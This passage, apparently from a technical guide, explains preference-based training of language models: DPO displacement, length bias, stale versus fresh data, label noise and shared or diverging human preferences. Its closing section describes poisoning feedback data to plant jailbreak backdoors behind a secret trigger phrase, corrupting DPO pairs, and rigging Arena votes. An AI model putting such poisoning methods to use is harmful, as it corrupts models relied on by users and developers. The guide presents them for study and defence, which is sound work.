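Relative to "Never", "No" has gained 0.5 in log-probability. With beta at 0.1, this raises the margin from 0 to 0.05 and lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.668, even though the model now usually says "Yes".

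Razin and colleagues saw this in real models when they used DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes".

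For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts how badly a pair will cause displacement. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = s^{+} \cdot s^{-} - \lVert s^{+} \rVert^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answers lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance didn't predict displacement. That is mildly reassuring for corrections, which are close to the original in wording, though the experiment didn't test them.

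An attempt to make two models refuse harmful requests more often had the opposite effect. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 refused only 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Both models trained on their own answers, so fresh data doesn't prevent displacement. Training on stored answers that other models had written and people had labelled didn't cause it.

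One remedy is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answer, as Misra and colleagues did with edits. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked better, raising refusals further above their starting level. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) offers another remedy, a loss that strengthens the penalty on a chosen answer as its probability falls. Without it, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under the new loss. However, a test of 20 DPO variants cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) gives developers reason to be cautious about switching losses. None beat the original once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons.

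Some reported cases of displacement are milder. *ACPO* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose and then fell back to about +2, while the reward of the rejected answers fell to −25. At +2, the chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model. But nearly all of the margin of 27 came from making the rejected answers less likely, which is weak evidence that the model had learned to write good answers.

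### Where the lost probability goes

Pushing down an answer that the model was unlikely to write can also make other unlikely answers less probable. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. For example, at some point in a rejected archive answer, the new model might give its most likely token a probability of 0.90, an alternative 0.08 and the archived token 0.02. One large training step against the archived token changes these to about 0.96, 0.04 and 0.003, halving the alternative's probability although nobody rejected it.

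*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes what researchers call the squeezing effect, in which probability shifts from all other responses to the one the model is most confident in. Old answers contain many words that a new model wouldn't have chosen, so training against them may mostly reinforce its existing habits. The damage can be worse in mathematics because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses are correct.

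*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives an example in which a model must return sound settings in a fixed format. At low beta, DPO on stored pairs broke the format. The pairs lacked examples of most of the ways an answer could go wrong. Online reinforcement learning kept the format intact in every test, even with no KL penalty, because the model wrote new answers during training and lost reward whenever the format was wrong.

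### Why answers get longer

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Anthropic dialogues and on Reddit summaries. In both datasets, the answers people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Chosen dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Yet after DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

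The researchers traced this to the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the stored answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. DPO had learned a reward that worked for answers of ordinary length and then extended it to lengths that no user had judged.

Their remedy subtracts α from the reward for every token. Repeating the DPO derivation with this new reward gives

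$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y^{+}) - \hat{r}(x, y^{-}) + \alpha\,(|y^{+}| - |y^{-}|)\big)\Big]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer begins training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from the cases where people preferred the shorter answer.

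Compared with ordinary DPO at the same average length, the new loss raised win rates by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogues, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before. The version with the length term kept improving over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers nearly half as long. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favor long ones, so its bias probably didn't produce this result. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a different correction that shortens answers by 10 to 40%.

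Sampling fresh answers doesn't solve the length problem if a reward model scores them. In chat experiments at Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025) found that answers generally grew longer during online training because the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. The team corrected for length when choosing which saved model to keep.

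### Stored answers against fresh ones

Studies in 2024 found that DPO on stored pairs did worse than online methods such as PPO, and that repeating DPO with new answers closed much of the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how recent the answers need to be by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and varying how often they updated the copy that wrote the answers to match the model in training. They also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Software checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers.

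| Method | When the answer-writing copy was updated | Mathematics (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | – | 78.7 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh answers helped a great deal, but they didn't have to come from the latest version of the model, and DPO did at least as well as GRPO. Even the "never" row used answers from the model's own starting version, so an archive of other models' answers could do even worse. Online DPO on chat alone improved chat but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

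Results published by He and colleagues in 2026 make the advantage of fresh answers look less general. They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-5.2 compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. On the Anthropic dialogues, the trained model won 84.3% of comparisons after DPO on stored pairs, 81.7% after DPO on fresh pairs and 81.6% after GRPO. On UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rates were 68.7%, 69.3% and 73.3%, in the same order.

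The difference may come from the labels. In the Meta experiments, the same judge labelled the stored and fresh answers. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the stored pairs kept their original labels, while a reward model predicted which fresh answer was better. Fresh answers are more relevant to the new model, but worse labels can cancel that benefit.

Their own method, Ultra-DPO, trains on the stored pairs with DPO. It also samples new answers and scores them with DPO's implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. It won 87.8% of comparisons on the dialogues and 77.9% on UltraFeedback. Even with half of the human labels, it beat every other method trained on all of them. But when they made the penalty on the new answers too weak, the model drifted far from the reference and its win rate fell.

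The best choice also depends on how good the model already is. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same AI judge to label stored answers from UltraFeedback and fresh answers to the same prompts. The judge also compared fresh answers directly with stored ones. The table gives the change in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

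| Model before this round | Comparisons won by its fresh answers | Gain from stored pairs | Gain from fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 62% | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr (7B) | 40% | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr after a round on stored pairs | 66% | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | +0.16 | −1.60 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and that a better one gains more from high-quality answers close to its own. They propose using the second column to decide when to train on the model's fresh answers, which they would do if those answers win more than half of the comparisons. The test failed once, when Zephyr had already been trained on a round of fresh pairs. Its answers won 58% of comparisons, but stored pairs still helped it more than fresh ones.

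A developer needs only a sample from an archive to run this test. A current model will usually write better answers than a model from several years ago, and when it does, the test favors new pairs. The archive may still help a small model or one early in its training.

### Which pairs to keep

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank answers and varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. When the rejected answer was always the worst available, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected one varied.

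The Olmo 3 developers put more weight on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, but imitating the chosen answers had made their model worse. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the chosen answers were still good examples for the model, and supervised fine-tuning alone raised its score from 12.7 to 35.8. Pairing the same answers with fresh rejected ones generated by the model during training gave 37.6, only slightly better. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that, with a small beta, DPO on such pairs is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

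Adding a few answers from the model being trained can still help. When that model wrote the rejected answers in 10% of the data, its score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% did not raise the score further.

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest isn't always best, either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had models write 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. This pairing often worked less well as the number of samples grew. The best rejected answers scored about two standard deviations below the average. With Llama 3, pairing these with answers two standard deviations above the average gave a win rate of 48.2%, around 3 points better than the usual method. Pairs of two good answers with similar scores gave only 34.6%. Rejecting the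 worst of five random answers and choosing the best of a larger set approximates the better pairing with less compute.

These results suggest keeping archived pairs whose chosen answer is better than what the new model would write, and whose rejected answer is clearly worse but not absurd. If both answers are poor by current standards, the pair is a bad training example even when the vote between them is accurate.

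### Using an archive to judge new answers

A common compromise is to train a reward model on the archived feedback, have the new model answer the archived prompts, and use the reward model to score the new answers. The reward model scores only the text of an answer, so it doesn't matter whether the new model would ever have written the old ones.

However, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. In He and colleagues' experiments, as models trained online against a reward model moved away from the reference model, they eventually agreed with held-out human choices less than half the time. A developer therefore needs some new human comparisons to check the reward model, even with a large archive.

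Companies that can afford it collect feedback in rounds. People judge the current model's answers, the developer trains on the results, and the new version writes the next set of answers. Meta used 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. Lambert says a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. Teams throw out more of the early batches while they refine the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, people continue to judge answers from a model the team has little confidence in.

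A training round can also combine old and new data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) describes three rounds that each mixed fresh pairs, labelled by an AI judge, with half of a stored dataset. The best version included safeguards against bad labels, excessive optimization and long answers.

A public platform can collect feedback in rounds without a contract if it serves the model it is training, because its users then always judge recent answers. The Meta results suggest that a short delay between updates does little harm, but they covered delays of up to 100 training steps, not months of human feedback.

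### What keeps its value

Different parts of a record age at different rates:

| Use of old feedback | How well it survives a new model |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Well, because the new model can answer them again |
| Corrections as examples to imitate | Well, while the edited answer is accurate and better than the new model's |
| Tests with checkable answers | Well, until every model passes them |
| Labels and choices for a reward model | Partly, because it has to judge new kinds of answers |
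| Pairs for DPO, or labels for KTO and BCO | Worst, because the losses depend on the new model's probabilities for old answers |

Lambert notes that instruction data, the human-written answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning, doesn't need to be as fresh as preference data. The developer wants the model to imitate the text, whoever wrote it, and the loss doesn't involve a rejected answer. Corrections share this advantage only in part. If a user changed "100" to "95" in the Denver answer, the number is still right years later, but the rest of the sentence is an old model's wording, and a much better model trained on it could learn to write worse prose.

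A developer can avoid this by using the correction as a test. The new model answers the Denver question in its own words, and software checks the answer for 95 °C. If the new model gets it wrong, the developer can train on that mistake. A fail mark without a correction is less useful because it applies to an answer the new model may never give, so someone has to judge the new model's answer from scratch.

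## How far can labels from the public be trusted?

A user's vote can surprise the developer for four reasons. The user may have misread an answer. They may share a habit with most other users, such as favoring longer answers. They may want something different from what the majority wants. Or they may be trying to manipulate the model. The records look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ, and correcting for mistakes can erase a minority's views.

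### Honest mistakes

Two people who compare the same answers often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), annotators could choose either response or a tie, and they agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60–75% range the paper gives for comparison. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items and exactly two agreed on 53%, so any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. Their choices matched the existing labels 56% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers had matched Anthropic's annotators 63% of the time.

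These figures mix mistakes with real differences of opinion. Asking the same person twice helps to separate them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for responses they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points.

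Suppose each person has a fixed preference and votes against it by mistake with probability ε. Their two votes match if both are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate is (1 − ε)² + ε². A repeat rate of 68% implies an ε of 20%. By the same formula, ε is about 15% for "much better" votes and 29% for "slightly better" votes. Some people may have changed their minds, which would make the true error rates lower.

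People are also poor at noticing when a record of their vote is wrong. In Wu's experiment, the page that asked for reasons sometimes showed the response the person had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants failed to object in 91% of 200 such cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Participants couldn't compare the two responses on that page, so the result doesn't mean that their original choices were careless. But a written reason is weak evidence that a vote was recorded correctly, and asking users to confirm their votes may catch few errors.

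Random labeling mistakes shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores more than they change its ranking of answers. If 95% of users would prefer answer B to answer A, the Bradley–Terry model scores B 2.94 higher. If 20% of votes are flipped at random, B's share falls to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and its lead falls to 1.21. A test that only checks which answer scores higher shows no change. But training shifts the policy less towards B, because the KL penalty weighs more against the smaller difference in reward.

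Wu trained reward models on the Anthropic dialogues with some of the labels swapped. With 10% swapped, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 points. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved when 33% were wrong. Wu also used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained on 50% swapped labels did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

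The harm from wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. In Wu's experiment, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This is worrying because users make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The experiment overstates the danger, though, because someone who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time, whereas Wu made all of those labels wrong.

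### Correcting DPO for a known error rate

If the developer knows what share of votes is wrong, two standard corrections to DPO can take it into account. Let m be the margin and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the ordinary DPO loss on a pair. The smoothed loss, known as conservative DPO, treats each vote as partly a vote for the other response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

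Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased. Its average over noisy votes differs from the ordinary DPO loss on correct ones. They subtract the second term instead, then rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

At the Denver margin of 0.5, ℓ(0.5) is 0.474 and ℓ(−0.5) is 0.974. With ε at 20%, the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.574. The unbiased loss is (0.379 − 0.195) / 0.6 = 0.307.

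| Loss | Value at a margin of 0.5 | Weight on the pair | Margin where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.474 | 0.38 | None |
| Smoothed | 0.574 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Unbiased | 0.307 | 0.71 | None |

The smoothed loss makes each vote count for less and stops widening the margin at 1.39, where the modelled preference is 80%. The unbiased loss makes each vote count for more. Mistaken votes therefore also push harder in the opposite direction, which offsets the extra push from correct ones. If a user mistakenly votes for A, the unbiased loss for that vote is 1.141. The average loss over four correct votes and one mistaken vote is then 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 = 0.474, which equals the ordinary loss on a correct vote.

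This works only on average over many votes. When a pair has a single vote, the unbiased loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and its weight never drops below 0.33, so it worsens DPO's tendency to treat one vote as certain. Wrong votes also increase the amount of data needed, whichever loss function is used. In the analysis by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, the amount grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of votes that are wrong. Training therefore needs 2.8 times as much data when 20% of votes are wrong, and 25 times as much when 40% are.

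They tested the losses by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, the average was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for the smoothed loss and 0.99 for the unbiased loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. On the Anthropic dialogues, they set ε to 10%. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters improved on its starting win rate by 51% with the unbiased loss, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with the smoothed loss. The review test suited the unbiased loss unusually well, because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. A real developer has to estimate the rate, for example by trying several values and checking the results on held-out data.

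### Estimating who or what is unreliable

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each annotator, which is less crude than using one rate for everyone. If two people who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B, the odds in favor of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25. B therefore has an 80% probability of being the better answer, even though it lost the vote.

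Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the method starts with a guess at the right answers. It measures how well each person agrees with the guess, uses those measurements to improve it, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It also estimates how often each person calls a tie. The developer then drops the pairs that come out as ties and gives more weight in training to pairs where reliable people agree.

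On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, this raised the Arena-Hard benchmark score of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) from 43.7 with ordinary DPO to 46.6, but lowered that of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) from 78.2 to 77.1. Much of the difference may come from discarding unclear pairs, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. But removing the pairs that annotators were least confident about raised Llama's score only to 45.2.

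Most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few pairs. That is a serious limitation for a public platform, where most users may vote only once or twice. HelpSteer2 also lacks annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a substitute, although the same position may not always belong to the same person.

Other methods estimate reliability for each pair, so they don't need to know who voted. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a DPO loss that gives each pair its own flip probability, the chance that its label is reversed. A pair with a flip probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the loss can train the model to prefer the response the voter rejected.

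*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each vote's effect among the possibilities that the vote is correct, that it is flipped, and that the responses are tied. It infers the shares from the margin by which the model in training favors one response over the other. If the model favors the rejected response strongly compared with its other pairs, most of the weight goes to "flipped". Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, models trained this way beat those trained with ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged nearly all of these comparisons.

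This approach could reinforce the model's own errors, because the model helps determine which votes are trusted. The researchers tried to limit this risk by training with ordinary DPO at first and applying only confident corrections. Even so, when they flipped 5% of labels, the method put 27% of its weight on "flipped". Some of the original labels were probably wrong too, but the method may also have reversed correct but surprising votes, which users often cast when they know something the model doesn't.

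### Biases that most people share

Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes, but it only makes a shared bias look more certain. Length is the best-measured example.

One large source of evidence is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's researchers added style to the calculation:

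$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(s_i - s_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here s_i and s_j are the models' scores, z_k is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and γ_k is that feature's effect on votes. Each difference was measured relative to the two answers' total, because 20 extra tokens matter more between short answers than between long ones, and the features were then put on a common scale. The coefficient γ_k was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

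If two models are equally good, the one whose answer is one unit longer therefore has a 56% chance of winning. Suppose a model's answers are always one unit longer than its rival's and win 58% of votes. The model's total lead is 0.32, and length accounts for 0.25 of it. If the answers were equally long, the model should win about 52% of votes.

Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control is now part of how Arena ranks models, according to its *FAQ*. The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. A longer answer can contain more of what the user needs, as answer B does in the Denver example, and LMSYS could not tell whether people liked long answers for their length or for their content. A randomized test could separate the two by showing people versions of one answer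 that differ only in padding.

Tone has a smaller measured effect than length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But after controls for which models wrote the answers, length and formatting, the coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect.

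A confident tone may be more dangerous than a cheerful one because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertively a model wrote and found that this changed how many factual errors people thought its answers contained. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

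The first answer shown can also have an advantage, though careful tests with people have found little sign of one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators picked the left-hand response in 51% of the comparisons where they had a preference. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the order reversed, and people gave the same verdict over 90% of the time. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference slightly favored the second response. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. On every criterion except safety, people preferred response A in 58 to 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but that could partly reflect which models wrote the A responses.

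Position probably matters most when the answers are hard to tell apart. Wu describes a psychology experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

Position is also the easiest bias to handle. If the interface shows each model's answer first in half of the comparisons, the advantage of position becomes noise and favors neither model. The developer can also record the order and add a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Randomizing the order doesn't reduce length bias, because an answer is the same length in either position. For length, the developer can show answers of similar length, or correct for it in the ranking or in the training loss, as Park and colleagues did with DPO.

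A developer who collects only overall preferences can't tell whether people found the preferred answer more truthful. PRIMEAPE's annotators judged truthfulness separately, checking facts when necessary and spending an average of 12 minutes on each comparison. They saw no difference in truthfulness in 72% of comparisons but called overall quality a tie in only 14%, so in at least 58% they picked an overall winner without thinking it more truthful. Asking separate questions doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting errors, though. *Style Over Substance* proposes scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which significantly improved the quality of evaluations by AI judges but not by crowd workers.

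Even a rare bias in the data can affect training. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, adding less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a particular format. If the other votes carry little information about formatting, a few consistent ones can determine which format the model prefers.

### When people want different things

Some votes against the majority are mistakes, but many come from people who want something different. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of responses that several people had judged. They set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent. People still disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2.

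The researchers then looked for reasons for the disagreements, and often found more than one for the same pair. The most common was how much detail to give, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 that it depends on the person. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements in both datasets. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

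So although people favor longer answers on average, some don't. A length correction removes the average preference but not this disagreement. Standard reward models don't capture the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored the two responses about as far apart when people disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every vote. A different design, which predicts a range of scores for each response, was better at identifying the pairs people disagreed about.

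Ordinary comparisons can also hide how much the answer matters to each person. Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 10 points. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of 0.41. But B's average value is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points.

If people voted less consistently when their preferences were weak, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the votes would partly reflect how strongly people feel. People who prefer A by 1 point would choose it only 73% of the time, and B would win overall with 56%. But this doesn't fix the problem in general, because once people care enough to vote consistently, caring more hardly changes their votes. If the majority preferred A by 3 points instead of 1, they would vote for A 95% of the time and A would win with 57%, even though B would still be worth 2.2 points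 more on average.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but doesn't appear in the data, such as their values, what they know or the instructions they were given. They prove that when a developer pools such choices, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count rather than by average value. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives.

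Under this rule, the result depends on which answers people compare. Suppose 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If users compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If they compare every pair equally often, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% because it always beats C. B then has the higher score, even though 60% of users still prefer A to B.

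The Anthropic dialogues contain a real case of hidden context. Some annotators were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the instructions behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which tends to be wide where the two groups would disagree. When they penalized responses for low scores in that distribution as well as for a low average, the model was less likely to favor harmful responses to prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. The penalty lowers the ratings of divisive answers, but it doesn't determine which group's preference should prevail.

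Two public datasets include information about the people who voted. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. The participants then had about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. People from different backgrounds tended to raise different topics, and which models ranked highest depended on who was in the sample. Unlike simple votes, the scores give some indication of how strongly people preferred a response, although one person may give a 90 where another with the same opinion would give a 70.

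The other, *Community Alignment*, has almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Before creating it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If every answer on offer reflects similar values, even a diverse group of voters can't express their different values. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers to each question, and showed that this helped training methods learn what different groups wanted.

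These findings conflict with the corrections for mistakes. If 80% of users prefer B and 20% sincerely prefer A, the unbiased DPO loss with ε set to 20% estimates the "true" share for B as (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 100%, which erases the minority's preference. Huang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it assumes that each pair has one true preference. It therefore gives a low reliability score to a person who consistently holds a minority view, just as it does to a careless one.

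Asking people to judge the same pair twice can help distinguish inconsistent voting from real differences in preference. If everyone votes against their own preference 20% of the time, each person gives the same answer twice 68% of the time. If they all share one preference, two different people also agree 68% of the time. But if 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, two different people agree only 51% of the time. A gap between the two rates therefore suggests real disagreement. Occasionally asking users to judge an old pair again would help the developer estimate this gap.

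### Deliberate manipulation

Unlike careless users, saboteurs can direct their false votes at one subject. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested how much false preference data would make a model behave harmfully when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. Corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to mislead the reward model when the phrase was present, but roughly 5% was necessary for the harmful behavior to persist through reinforcement learning into the final model.

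DPO may be easier to corrupt, since it trains the policy directly on each pair. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) made DPO-trained models behave harmfully by corrupting as little as 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for PPO-based methods. They reached the lower figure by choosing which pairs to corrupt, which requires more access than an ordinary user has.

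In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed that one user could also have a lasting effect on a model just by writing prompts and giving the answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, if the model was later trained on those votes. In their experiments, this introduced false facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news, which then appeared in answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers ran the training themselves, so the result doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot, whose developers may filter votes before training.

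A low overall percentage of false votes can also be misleading on a public platform. Suppose the platform has 100,000 votes, and only 20 of them, all correct, concern the safe dose of a particular medicine. Then 21 false votes would form a majority on that question while making up about 0.02% of the data. Corrections for random errors don't help, because a correction based on an overall error rate of 0.02% changes almost nothing.

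Public rankings have a similar weakness, and model developers have a financial reason to exploit it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) estimated that making 10% of votes careless or dishonest could change a model's rank by up to five places.

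*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found, using Arena data, that dishonest voting, strategic choices about which models to enter, and strategic choices of prompts can all change the rankings. The choice of models matters because Bradley–Terry rankings share the weaknesses of the Borda count, as shown with answers A, B and C. The dataset was smaller than the site's full set of votes, and rankings based on more votes would probably take more false votes to change. The main results also assume that voters can tell which model wrote each answer, although the site hides the names.

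### Defences and their costs

Identity checks and rate limits make it harder to cast false votes. Chatbot Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and its developers worked with outside researchers to add logins and tests that distinguish people from software. The researchers' analysis suggests that these measures together substantially raise the cost of manipulation. A rate limit does little without an identity check, because one person can open many accounts. With a limit of 20 votes a day, casting 500 votes takes 25 days from one account but a single day from 25 accounts. But strict identity checks may drive away honest users, particularly those with good reason to remain anonymous.

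A platform can also compare each user's votes with votes it already trusts. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper describing the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a user's votes fitted the pattern of past votes on the same models. In a small trial, the test caught up to 90% of suspicious users and cleared 60 to 70% of ordinary ones. That may be useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it is too inaccurate for automatic bans. If 10 of every 1,000 users were manipulators, the test would catch at most nine of them and wrongly flag about 300 to 400 honest people.

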